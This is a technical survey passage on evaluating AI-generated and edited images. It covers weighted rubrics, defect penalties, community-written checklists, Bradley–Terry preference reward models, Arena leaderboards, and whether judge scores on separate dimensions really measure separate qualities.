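A plain yes/no list weighs a misspelled sign and a slightly wrong shade of brown equally, and gives no partial credit. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a model that writes a fuller rubric for each input, with the dimensions to score, a weight for each, and a description of what each scoring level means. The same model then scores two candidate images on every dimension and combines the scores using the weights.

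For the dogs and the sign, the model might give 40 percent of the weight to the dogs, 40 percent to the lettering and 20 percent to the look of the image. Suppose image A gets 8, 2 and 9 out of 10 on these dimensions, and a third image, C, gets 6, 9 and 6. A's total is 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8 and C's is 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2, so C wins because its sign is readable. For a prompt without any text, the model could drop the lettering and spread its weight over other dimensions.

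Multimodal RewardBench 2 tests scorers against human choices between two images. The larger, 9-billion-parameter version of the model matched the human choice in 72.0 percent of text-to-image pairs and 75.4 percent of editing pairs. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it was built on, matched 66.3 and 64.4 percent before this training. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger general model, matched 74.4 and 74.9 percent. The improvement over Qwen3.5-9B is substantial, especially for edits, but it comes from the rubric and the additional training together. A scorer trained on the same human preferences without a rubric might have improved too.

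*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, August 2026) uses a third design, which adds penalties and splits the work between two models. GPT-5.4-Pro writes the criteria from the prompt and the generated image. Gemini 3.1 Pro then decides which criteria the image meets, explains each decision in one sentence and labels each failure with one of eleven codes, such as a miscount or garbled text.

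The writer produces four to eight positive criteria from the prompt, each worth between 1 and 10 points. It also considers seven standing categories of defect and writes a negative criterion for each one that could plausibly apply:

- distorted anatomy or geometry
- objects that nobody requested
- duplicated subjects
- illegible text
- implausible lighting or reflections
- colour bleeding from one object into another
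- anything that the prompt explicitly ruled out

Each defect found in the image costs between 1 and 10 points. The final score is

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points possible × 100)

One prompt described a green mailbox shaped like a car, with four wheels and a sign reading "1118 PRINTERY RD." FLUX.2, an image model from Black Forest Labs, earned 44 of 54 points by meeting every positive criterion except the car shape. It lost 6 points for a post that passed through a tyre, 5 for unrequested additions and 6 for garbled characters on the sign. Its score was (44 − 17)/54 × 100 = 50.0.

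The same case shows how hard it is to keep criteria separate. The scorer gave FLUX.2 ten points because the sign's wording matched the prompt exactly, then deducted six because some of its small lettering was garbled. Without that penalty, the score would have been 61.1. Abdoli and colleagues tell the checklist writer never to count a fact twice, but a requirement for correct text and a penalty for garbled text are bound to overlap.

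On 48 difficult prompts, Gemini 3 Pro Image averaged 84.8, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. Abdoli and colleagues did not compare these scores with human ratings, so we don't know how well the two agree. Gemini 3 Pro Image's 2.5-point lead over FLUX.2 is especially uncertain because, as Abdoli and colleagues acknowledge, the scorer also belongs to Google's Gemini family.

### What does the question mean?

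Yes/no questions made by splitting up a prompt can still be unclear. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops with 27 people to write checklists for six objects. Blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, and residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu discussed objects such as the Kasavu saree. For each object, the workshop leader and a colleague who had not attended applied the finished checklist to 50 generated images.

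One criterion for the guide cane was that the body "must have sections that are a white color". The colleague took this to mean at least two white sections, whereas the checklist's author meant that one was enough. They agreed on 88 percent of images for that question. Agreement was lower, at 58 percent, on the criterion that a saree must not have "heavy embellishment". The author remembered that participants had accepted decoration on the golden border, while the colleague thought the rule forbade any decoration.

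These disagreements add up when an image has to meet every criterion, as it did in this study. For the guide cane, the checklist's author and the colleague gave the same overall verdict on only 64 percent of images. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with the author on 84 percent. But it agreed with people 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white and only 39 percent of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells, which matters far more to someone who reads braille.

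An ambiguous question is at least easy to find and fix. If two people give an image 5 and 8 out of 10, they may not know why they disagree. Here, comparing the answers traced the disagreement to one phrase, and Johnson and colleagues note that changing it to "at least one section" would resolve it. Questions about degree are harder to fix, but sample images and notes on borderline cases could give a new rater some of the context that the question's author had.

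Language models can also write questions that are clear but wrong. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a checklist for a braille notetaker, the checklist required a screen for visual feedback. The community's checklist ruled screens out because blind users can't read them. For the mridangam, a South Indian drum, GPT-4o left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Its checklist for the Kasavu saree was much closer to the community's, so the risk is greatest for objects the model has little information about.

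Another way to avoid misreading a prompt is to build the prompt and its checklist together. In *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program selects a subject, a constraint such as a number or a position, and one supporting detail such as the lighting. A language model turns this selection into a prompt, and the checklist comes from the same selection. The judge then uses the checklist to compare two images, with instructions to ignore beauty and style. The method can supply an almost unlimited number of new prompts, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test, but it doesn't work for prompts that users have already written.

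### Additions that nobody requested

Most checklists reward an image for including what the prompt asks for. An image of two brown dogs beside a sign reading "OPEN" would pass all six questions in the tree above even if it also showed a cat with five legs. No question covers the cat because Ban and colleagues tell the checklist writer not to ask about anything that the prompt neither mentions nor implies.

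One answer is to use the seven defect categories of Abdoli and colleagues, under which the cat would count as an unrequested object and its fifth leg as distorted anatomy. But penalizing every addition can be unfair. A prompt for dogs beside a shop sign leaves room for a pavement, a door and perhaps a passer-by, and an image without any of them might look unfinished. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train image models and add questions about unwanted content only when a prompt calls for strict adherence.

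Edits are harder to cover with a checklist. If the instruction is to make the red car blue, the checklist can include questions about the windows, the roof and the fence, but it can't name everything that should stay the same. The writer could cover the rest by adding "Is everything except the car unchanged?" That question is useful, but it is a fixed dimension for source consistency, and the judge again has to decide how much a small change matters.

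### One test for every model?

When the rubric writer sees the image, two image models can be scored with different rubrics for the same prompt. Abdoli and colleagues intend the positive criteria and their weights to be the same for every model, with only the wording and the defects varying, but their own examples don't always follow this rule. For a prompt about four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8, the correct numbering was worth 10 points in Hunyuan's rubric, 9 in Ideogram's and 8 in Gemini's.

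In this case the difference hardly matters. Hunyuan earned 23 of 51 points and lost 16 to penalties, for a score of 13.7. If the numbering had been worth 8 points, as it was for Gemini, the total would have been 49 and the score 14.3. The choice of which defects to penalize could matter more, because a single penalty can subtract 10 points. Gemini lost points for garbled text under two criteria and Hunyuan under one. A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether Gemini's image had more garbled text or the writer had split the same problem into more criteria.

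Abdoli and colleagues have a good reason to show the writer the image: it can then name, for example, a specific object that appears twice, which gives the scorer something definite to check. They also withhold the name of the image model and leave every verdict to the scorer. But they concede that the writer could still make the test easier or harder based on the image.

A fairly simple fix is that the writer could produce the positive criteria and weights once, from the prompt alone, as Ban and colleagues do with their questions. The same criteria would then apply to every image, along with the same seven defect categories with fixed penalties. The defect criteria would be less specific, but two images' scores could no longer differ because their criteria did.

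## The case for learning the score from human preferences

Anyone who writes a rubric has to decide how much each fault counts, using weights, minimums or penalties. People comparing two pictures don't calculate this way. They might forgive a missing pigeon in a beautiful street scene, yet reject an otherwise perfect portrait because one eye looks wrong. Garbled letters spoil a poster but barely matter on a distant shop sign.

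A rubric author could write down a few such rules, but there are too many to list, and people can often choose between two images without being able to explain why they prefer one. The argument for a learned score is that developers should collect many of these choices and train a model to learn the weights from them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods for turning choices into scores rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a score s and assumes that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

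P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 70 of 100. Solving the formula for the score differences gives s_A − s_B = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 and s_B − s_C = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. These add up to a difference of about 1.25 between A and C, so the predicted chance of A beating C is 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)), or about 78 percent, even if nobody has compared the two. With many items, a program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

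The model assumes that a single ranking fits everyone. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. If half the voters prefer photographs and half prefer watercolours, the scores show only the average.

On a public leaderboard, the items are image models, and each has one score. In a reward model, the items are individual images, and a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the image, so it can also score images that nobody has voted on. To train the network, developers feed it pairs with a known winner and adjust it to reduce the loss

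loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

which is also the form in *BaseReward* (2025), a general recipe for multimodal reward models. If the network puts the winner 1.25 ahead, the loss is about 0.25. If it puts the loser 1.25 ahead, the loss is about 1.50. Developers used people's choices in much this way in 2023 to train ImageReward, PickScore and HPS, the best-known early reward models for text-to-image generation.

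### Leaderboards built on blind votes

Arena, where visitors vote between the outputs of unnamed models, reports its scores on the Elo scale. A difference of 1 in s is about 174 Elo points.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI holds the top five places on Arena's text-to-image board. The leader has 1429 ± 5 points, ahead of Microsoft's best model in sixth place (1329) and Google's in seventh (1328). The leader appears to be GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, which was first when The Rundown AI, a newsletter, checked the board on 9 September. Since Arena's slightly earlier ranking, its score has moved only from 1427 to 1429, while its votes have risen from about 40,000 to 58,000. Despite the 100-point gap, voters should prefer the Microsoft model's image to the leader's 36 percent of the time.

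Arena's leaderboard for single-image edits was based on 26.8 million votes by 22 May 2026. An OpenAI model led with 1467 points. The next five models, from OpenAI, xAI and Google, scored between 1387 and 1392, too close for the votes to separate them. CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, later listed Sunburst at 1520 ± 9 for edits.

Scores from different leaderboards aren't comparable, because the formula uses only differences between scores and each site can choose its own starting point. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks three OpenAI models highest, with Sunburst first at 1195. Sunburst leads GPT Image 2 by 24 points there (a win rate of about 53 percent) and by about 47 points on Arena (about 57 percent). Different voters, prompts or quality settings could explain why the two leads differ.

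### Training on rated dimensions

A vote doesn't show why someone preferred an image, so some researchers collect ratings on separate dimensions and train on those. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for editing, using 9,557 edit instructions with source images, mostly from public benchmarks. Six image editors produced 12 results for each instruction, and trained annotators rated seven of the 12 from 1 to 4 on two dimensions. The first, instruction following, covers accuracy, completeness and the absence of unrequested changes, so it includes source consistency. The second, visual quality, covers plausibility, artefacts and aesthetics.

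The training set contains about 200,000 pairs, because each of the 9,557 instructions has seven images, which form 21 pairs. Wu and colleagues worked out the winner of each pair from the images' combined ratings, and only one annotator had rated each image. Since nobody chose between the images directly, the training data can't show how people trade a more faithful edit against a better-looking one, which was the main reason to learn from choices.

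The reward model is a general multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters and two added outputs, one for each dimension. Each output gives a score and an estimate of its uncertainty. The model averages the two scores and computes the probability that the higher-rated image is preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. High uncertainty moves the probability towards 50 percent, which limits the loss on pairs with unreliable ratings.

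Some pairs tie because one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. Wu and colleagues add each such pair to the training set twice, once with each image as the winner, and argue that this teaches the model about trade-offs. But a model minimises its loss on two opposite labels by giving both images the same overall score, so it may mostly learn that the two are equally good.

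Training the model on pairs of images worked much better than training it to predict ratings. Accuracy on GenAI-Bench, a set of human votes on edits, was 64.0 percent with pairs and 49.6 percent without. If the same annotator rated both images, a likely reason is that a lenient annotator raises both ratings without changing their order.

Averaging the two dimensions also beat using the lower of their scores, as *VIEScore* does within each of its two categories, by 64.0 to 60.0 percent. This is little evidence that people let strengths in one dimension make up for weaknesses in the other, because adding the two scores gave only 59.6 percent, although a sum ranks images exactly as an average does. Gaps of four points can evidently come from details of the training.

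The table compares the finished model with general judges. All figures are percentages except those for *ImagenHub*, which are Spearman correlations with human ratings. Wu and colleagues made the EditReward-Bench test set from the same pool of images, with three annotators per image. Its overall figure includes groups of three and four images, where a scorer has to get every pair right.

| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | *ImagenHub* | EditReward-Bench, pairs | EditReward-Bench, overall |
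|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.9 | 33.4 | – | 25.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 40.5 | 38.6 | 0.186 | 52.7 | 29.8 |
| EditReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.0 | 59.5 | 0.362 | 57.0 | 36.8 |
| EditReward, built on MiMo-VL-7B | 65.7 | 63.6 | 0.352 | 56.5 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 | 59.6 | 47.3 | 0.409 | 57.5 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.0 | 47.6 | 0.416 | 58.6 | 38.0 |

Training clearly helped a small open model, which went from well behind GPT-5 to ahead of it on GenAI-Bench and AURORA-Bench. The results on the other two tests are less impressive. On *ImagenHub*, both general judges did better than EditReward, and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the correlation between people (0.418). On EditReward-Bench, the best trained model led Gemini by 0.4 points overall and scored below it on simple pairs, even though the test came from the same source as the training data.

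Ye and colleagues trained a scorer, ImgEdit-Judge, on 200,000 rating records balanced across tasks and scores. The records appear to be GPT-4o's ratings from the quality check on their dataset, so ImgEdit-Judge learned to imitate GPT-4o's scoring, and human scores were used only to test it. On 60 images, almost 70 percent of its scores were within one point of the human score, more than for GPT-4o-mini or for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on.

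Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a scale from 1 to 5. If people used all five scores equally often, a judge that always answered 3 would pass 60 percent of the time. With only 60 images, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the result doesn't rule out that the judge being tested is no better than one that always answers 3.

Q-Eval-100K, a dataset of generated images and videos, is closer to the original idea because its labels come from people. They rated visual quality and prompt alignment separately, so a beautiful picture of the wrong animal can score high on quality and low on alignment.

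### Trained scorers against general judges

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of scorer on outputs from strong image models, using 1,000 pairs for generation and 1,000 for editing. The researchers first removed easy pairs, on which nine general judges almost all agreed. Three annotators then compared the images in each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped the unclear cases. On the final pairs, annotators agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time for generation and 96 percent for editing.

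The table shows how often each scorer picked the image people preferred. The *RubricRM* paper reports the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for RubricRM, the model from the previous section that writes its own weighted rubric.

| Scorer | Kind | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Trained on preferences | 54.0 | – |
| VQAScore | One yes/no question | 58.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | General judge | 60.3 | 65.0 |
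| Qwen3-VL-32B | General judge | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 | General judge | 70.5 | 73.8 |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | Trained on preferences, with a rubric | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General judge | 74.4 | 74.9 |

ImageReward did barely better than guessing, probably because of its age. It learned from images made in 2022 and 2023, when the worse image in a pair often had an obvious flaw, and it is also much smaller than GPT-5. The way Hu and colleagues selected the pairs doesn't explain the result, since removing pairs that general judges found easy should, if anything, have lowered the general judges' scores. RubricRM also learned from preferences, and it performs about as well as the best general judge. The test is therefore only weak evidence against learning from preferences, though it is strong evidence against using old reward models on new images.

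For editing, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) introduces two benchmarks. In Edit-Compass, a general judge uses a written rubric to score image editors on 2,388 edits in 36 tasks. Google's Nano Banana Pro scores highest, at 3.99, and the best open model, Qwen-Image-Edit, scores 2.69. EditReward-Compass uses the same instructions to test the scorers. It contains 2,251 pairs, and five experts had to agree on the winner of each.

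Many of these pairs show two attempts by the same editing model, because a reward model has to compare such attempts when developers use it for training. These pairs make the test harder, and Hu and colleagues found that judges' agreement with people was up to 12 points lower when both images came from the same model than when they came from different models.

| Scorer on EditReward-Compass | Instruction | Source consistency | Visual quality | Overall |
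|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 42.7 | 21.7 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| EditReward, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.2 | – | 63.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 76.7 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 74.3 |

General judges are far ahead overall, but EditReward has the best score for visual quality, 19 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the case for learning from human preferences. A strong general model can check whether an editor has turned a car blue, because that is easy to put into words. Visual quality is harder to describe, and human ratings helped most there. The overall score hides this because pairs about the instruction dominate it. An unweighted average of Gemini's three scores would be 62.6.

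Ties could explain part of EditReward's lead. Several figures in the table are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two images, which suggests that ties count as errors. A judge that rates in whole points often gives both images the same rating, while EditReward's decimal scores almost never tie. The tie rule made a large difference in *GenArena* too.

General judges can also improve without any preference data. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on single-image edits rose from 34 to 47 percent when the rubric from EditReward-Compass replaced an older set of instructions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy rose from 60.0 to 70.5 percent when it was allowed to reason before answering. By comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B gained about nine points from the training behind *EditScore* (2025), a reward model for edits whose own benchmark is also called EditReward-Bench.

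### What a single score hides

The main objection to a preference score is that it doesn't come with reasons. If an image gets a low score, a developer can't tell whether people would dislike the hands, the lettering or the colours. Leaderboards have the same problem. Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranks above Recraft V4, for example, but a developer couldn't tell from their Elo scores that Hunyuan is worse at following long prompts.

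A single score can also underweight failures that are rare but important. Suppose one in twenty of model A's images has badly garbled text and always loses to model B's, while the rest are prettier than B's and win 60 percent of votes. A then wins 0.95 × 60 = 57 percent of votes overall, for a lead of about 49 Elo points. Without the garbled text, the lead would be about 70. A would still rank well above B, even though a company that prints medicine labels might refuse to use a model that ruins one label in twenty.

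The same thing happens when developers train a reward model, because the loss is an average over all pairs. A fault that decides one pair in a hundred has little effect on the average, and none if the voters didn't notice it.

Leaderboards recover some of the detail by sorting votes by type of prompt. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain over the previous version of 79 points overall and 91 points for text rendering. But a category only determines which prompts are included, and voters can still judge the images on other qualities. If two generated posters both contain a spelling mistake, a voter can choose the prettier one, and that vote counts towards the text-rendering score.

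Defenders of learned scores can reply that developers don't have to train on overall choices. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images along with text, video, audio and 3D, attaches a written criterion to each pair in its benchmark. One image can then win on lettering and the other on lighting, and a scorer has to predict the winner for the criterion it is given. *Omni-Reward* also argues that a fixed winner for each pair can't capture how much people's tastes differ. Developers can collect extra examples of rare failures, much as Ye and colleagues balanced their records so that high scores didn't far outnumber low ones.

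How much detail this restores depends on the data and the loss. EditReward's training data combines the colour of the car and the state of the house in one rating, so the model can't learn from it to score source consistency separately. Its loss, as Wu and colleagues write it, also uses only the average of the model's two outputs. The formula doesn't tie one output to instruction following and the other to visual quality, so a developer who wants to use them as separate scores should first check them against separate human ratings.

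Rating images by dimension also brings back some of the work that learning from choices was supposed to avoid. The annotators for EditReward followed written guidelines that define each level from 1 to 4, and somebody had to decide what those guidelines would cover. The trained model can still use the examples to learn details the guidelines don't specify, such as how strange a shadow has to look before people mark an image down. But if the guidelines omit a kind of fault entirely, the ratings will contain little information about it.

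## Whether separate scores measure separate things

Any rubric with more than one score assumes that a judge can assess one quality of an image and ignore the others. Some researchers explicitly instruct the judge to do so. The judge in *GEditBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, must evaluate "Instruction Adherence ONLY". In *FreqEdit* (2025), a method for making several edits in a row, the judge must disregard visual quality when scoring how well a result follows the instruction. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Complex-Edit*, tell the judge to give an untouched photograph 0 for following the instruction and 10 for preserving the source.

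Other researchers doubt that separate scores measure separate things. Ye and colleagues write that adherence "cannot be fully separated" from the other qualities of an edit, so they cap the other two scores. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges asked about one quality often score how good the image looks overall.

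Separate scores can fail to measure separate things for two reasons. Definitions can overlap, so that one fault belongs under two headings. Even with clear definitions, a judge's impression of one quality can affect its score for another, which psychologists call a halo effect. Better wording may fix overlapping definitions without reducing the halo effect.

### One fault, two headings

Suppose a prompt asks for a shop sign reading "OPEN" and the image shows "OPNE" in crisp letters. Under the human rubric in *ImagenHub*, the image fails to follow the prompt but can still get full marks for perceptual quality (PQ). Tang and colleagues instead treat text rendering as a dimension of quality. *GMO-E²DIT* (2026), which covers edits to product photographs, puts text problems under "edit fidelity", a score for whether the edited content is correct and looks natural. It has a separate score for carrying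 out the instruction exactly, so "OPNE" could lose marks twice.

A reasonable rule is to count well-formed letters in the wrong order as an alignment failure and shapes that aren't letters as an artefact. But if the prompt asked for a sign that reads "OPEN", a sign covered in such shapes is also an alignment failure.

*VIEScore* counts a sixth finger on a hand as an artefact rather than a lack of naturalness. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, also ask raters about artefacts but tell them not to count deformed objects, because anatomy has its own score. Whether *VIEScore* uses the artefact or the naturalness sub-score for the finger often doesn't affect the final score, because PQ is the lower of the two. If the image is otherwise good, the finger lowers PQ equally either way. But the two papers' artefact scores aren't directly comparable,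 because they measure different things.

For edits, rubrics differ mainly in which score they lower for unrequested changes. If the instruction is to make the car blue and the editor also replaces the fence, Yang and colleagues lower only the score for "identity preservation", their name for source consistency. *VIEScore* counts the fence under semantic consistency (SC), and the reward model EditReward counts it under instruction following. An editor that often changes backgrounds could therefore score well on "instruction following" in one paper and badly in another.

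Yang and colleagues settle some of these cases with examples in their rubric. A car that turns blue but keeps a red tint in its reflections gets 7 or 8 out of 10 for instruction following, although the tint might count as a realism fault under another rubric. A car that changes shape along with its colour gets 5 or 6 for identity preservation. The detailed rubric raised GPT-4o's correlation with human comparisons only slightly, from 0.434 to 0.446 for instruction following, 0.450 to 0.451 for identity preservation and 0.207 to 0.234 for perceptual quality.

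A judge that is shown only the image and asked whether it looks natural may penalise flat colours and huge eyes even when the user requested a cartoon. This could happen in *VIEScore* and in the work of Han and colleagues. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) excuses visual defects that the user explicitly requested, but its judge needs the instruction to apply that exception.

*GEditBench v2* avoids part of the problem by comparing two edits made from the same instruction. If the instruction asks for a cartoon and both editors produce one, neither has an advantage in realism. An editor that ignores the request and returns a photograph might win on quality, but it should lose on adherence.

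### What happens when the judge sees the instruction

Yang and colleagues found that showing the judge the instruction, which might stop it from marking down the cartoon, made it much worse at scoring quality. They had considered doing this for requests such as adding motion blur to vehicles, where the user asks for something that normally counts as a defect. Ku and colleagues had found a similar decline when they gave GPT-4V all the inputs.

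| Test of perceptual quality (PQ) scores | Judge | Correlation with people, result only | Correlation with people, inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VIEScore*, text-guided editing | GPT-4V | 0.427 | 0.226 |
| *VIEScore*, combining two reference subjects | GPT-4V | 0.303 | 0.073 |
| *Complex-Edit* | GPT-4o | 0.234 | 0.046 |

The correlations in the two papers aren't directly comparable. Ku and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings of individual images. Yang and colleagues used 800 pairs of edits by Imagen 3 and SeedEdit, with instructions that combined one to eight simple changes. At least two people compared each pair on every dimension, and the researchers correlated these people's choices with the difference between the judge's scores for the pair.

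Extra pictures may have made the judge less accurate in *VIEScore*, but they can't explain the fall in correlation in *Complex-Edit*, which added only the text of the instruction. Leakage seems more likely. For example, a judge given the instruction "make the car blue" might lower the quality score because the car is red. The fall in correlation doesn't prove this, because more random scores would also cause it. A direct test would check whether adding the instruction moved the quality scores towards the scores for instruction following.

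People seem to cope better with the extra information. The human raters in *ImagenHub* saw the inputs, and their quality ratings still correlated with each other at about 0.51 on both tasks in the table.

For these judges, hiding the instruction was worth the risk of occasionally marking down a cartoon that was requested. A compromise would be to tell the judge only the requested style. These experiments gave the judge either all of the inputs or none, so they don't show whether that would work. Newer judges may also be less easily confused by the full inputs.

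A judge needs the source, the instruction and the result to score either alignment or source consistency, so hiding information can't separate the two. Yang and colleagues ask for both scores in the same prompt and warn the judge that a low score for one shouldn't affect the other. The judge could at least give very different scores. On the hardest instructions, the editor AnyEdit averaged 1.6 for instruction following and 8.15 for identity preservation.

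### Correlated scores can be correct

The qualities a judge scores may themselves be related, so scores that rise and fall together are not proof of leakage. Even a perfect judge's scores would reflect such a relationship. As the instructions in *Complex-Edit* grew from one change to eight, AnyEdit's score for following them fell from 5.9 to 1.6, while its score for perceptual quality rose from 6.8 to 7.3. One plausible reason is that an editor that changes less has fewer chances to damage the image. *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests generation from several reference images, also reports a tension between following visual instructions and avoiding artefacts.

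Research on essay marking has the same difficulty. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that good writers tend to be good at several things, so correlated marks for different traits aren't enough to show a halo effect. After adjusting for this, the study compared the LLM judges with two human raters on each of two sets of essays, and no judge showed a larger halo effect than the more halo-prone human. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers calibrated the scores, so the result may not carry over to images. But it suggests that human raters are a poor standard for perfectly separate scoring.

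Parthasarathy and colleagues made a similar comparison for images. More than 40 AI researchers each compared about 30 pairs of generated images on seven attributes: aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition (whether objects have the right positions and numbers), style, the presence of requested objects, and overall quality. Multimodal models then answered the same questions.

People's overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings for every attribute except the presence of requested objects, and most closely with aesthetics. Their ratings for composition and requested objects also correlated, as did, more weakly, those for anatomy and artefacts and those for aesthetics and style. GPT-4o's attribute ratings correlated with its overall rating but hardly at all with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings for aesthetics correlated with those for anatomy, and its ratings for composition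 with those for requested objects. Its overall rating depended more on requested objects than people's did.

Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned how people relate these attributes. GPT-4o's weak correlations could also mean that it separated the attributes better than people did, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, its agreement with people was low, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.23 across the attributes, and noisy ratings tend to correlate weakly. Second, people answered all the questions about a pair on one screen, whereas the model got a separate prompt for each attribute. That difference alone could make people's answers more alike across attributes.

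The researchers also tested some attributes separately, using images made to differ in only one respect. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body with its joints in normal positions in half the images and impossible positions in the rest.

| Attribute | GPT-4o's correlation with people, generated pairs | Accuracy on separate yes/no test: human | Accuracy on separate yes/no test: GPT-4o |
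|---|---|---|---|
| Requested objects | 0.501 | – | – |
| Composition | 0.467 | 99% | 75.2% |
| Anatomy | 0.398 | 78.2% | 51.6% |
| Aesthetics | 0.376 | – | – |
| Artefacts | 0.349 | – | – |
| Style | 0.337 | 79% | 61.8% |

On the generated pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people least about style and artefacts. On the separate tests, models clearly did worst on anatomy, where none of the general models did meaningfully better than guessing. They often rejected unusual but possible poses, such as a person kicking a ball.

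GPT-4o may have done better on anatomy in the generated pairs by relying on other qualities. If the image with the worse hands also tends to look worse overall, a judge can often pick the right one without examining the hands. The rendered bodies looked much the same apart from their joints, so GPT-4o couldn't do this with them. The two tests also showed different kinds of fault, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a judge's agreement with people on a named dimension is weak evidence that it is assessing that dimension.

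### High scores for the wrong reason

Tang and colleagues tried to measure this shortcut by taking the images that people had rated 3 or lower out of 5 on one dimension and counting how many the judge rated 4 or higher. With direct scoring, the judge rated an average of 44.4 percent of these images 4 or higher across six dimensions, including text rendering, consistent lighting and whether a surface looked pleasant to touch.

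The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then broke each dimension into three to five visible features and wrote specific questions about them. For "human vitality", the features might include a candid pose and the facial expression. The judge answered these questions and compared each image with two examples that people had scored, one good and one bad. With this method, only 8.6 percent of the poor images got high scores.

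This large fall may overstate how much the questions reduced leakage. A judge that is lenient about everything would also give many poor images a 4, and the two human-scored examples help correct that leniency. When Tang and colleagues tried the questions and the examples separately on ordinary image-quality tests, the questions helped more on one dataset and the examples more on another.

Rankings are more informative because leniency doesn't change them. The Spearman correlation with human judgments rose from 0.501 to 0.666 across the six dimensions and from 0.480 to 0.673 for text rendering. For lighting, it rose only from −0.057 to 0.204. Specific questions can make a judge check the shadows, but that doesn't help much if it can't determine which way they should fall.

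### One prompt or four

If a judge mixes dimensions, asking about each one in a separate prompt might help. Grebe and colleagues tested this while studying ways to protect photographs from unwanted AI edits. Five people assessed 300 edited images. An edit counted as successful only if it carried out the request, made no other important changes, preserved identities and had no major visual defects.

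The researchers gave two judges the same criteria in two ways. One way was a joint prompt that asked for a single verdict on the edit. The other was a set of four prompts that each asked about one kind of failure, and the edit failed if the judge reported any of them. The table compares the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of the five people.

| Judge | Agreement, joint prompt | Kappa | Agreement, separate prompts | Kappa |
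|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.0% | 0.60 | 88.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.9% | 0.37 | 56.5% | 0.22 |

Separating the questions made almost no difference to Gemini, while Qwen did much worse. Gemini's increase of 1.7 percentage points comes from five of 300 images, and its kappa fell slightly.

Part of Qwen's decline could come from the rule for combining its answers. If a judge wrongly reports each kind of failure in 10 percent of good edits, and these mistakes are independent, a good edit passes all four questions only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent of the time. The joint prompt also described the original scene and the intended result, which the separate prompts left out. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of separating the questions, but it does show that four prompts aren't always better than one. This fits the earlier finding that judges did slightly better with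 a whole checklist than with one question at a time.

Separate prompts seem most useful when they let the researcher hide something from the judge, as PQ scoring does with the instruction. Grebe and colleagues' separate prompts all included both images and the instruction, so the judge could still react to a fault that the score wasn't meant to measure.

### How should the scores be combined?

Which edit ranks higher can depend on the formula used to combine a judge's scores. Edit A is the earlier example, which turned the car blue but added a floor to the house. Edit B gets the colour slightly wrong and makes smaller changes elsewhere. Edit A scores 9 for editing success, 3 for overediting, 8 for naturalness and 6 for artefacts. Edit B scores 6, 5, 6 and 5 in the same order.

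| Rule | Edit A | Edit B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 6.5 | 5.5 | A |
| Geometric mean of all four | 6.0 | 5.48 | A |
| *VIEScore*'s rule | 4.24 | 5.0 | B |
| Lowest sub-score | 3 | 5 | B |

*VIEScore*'s rule also uses a geometric mean, so it is taking the minimum that changes the winner here.

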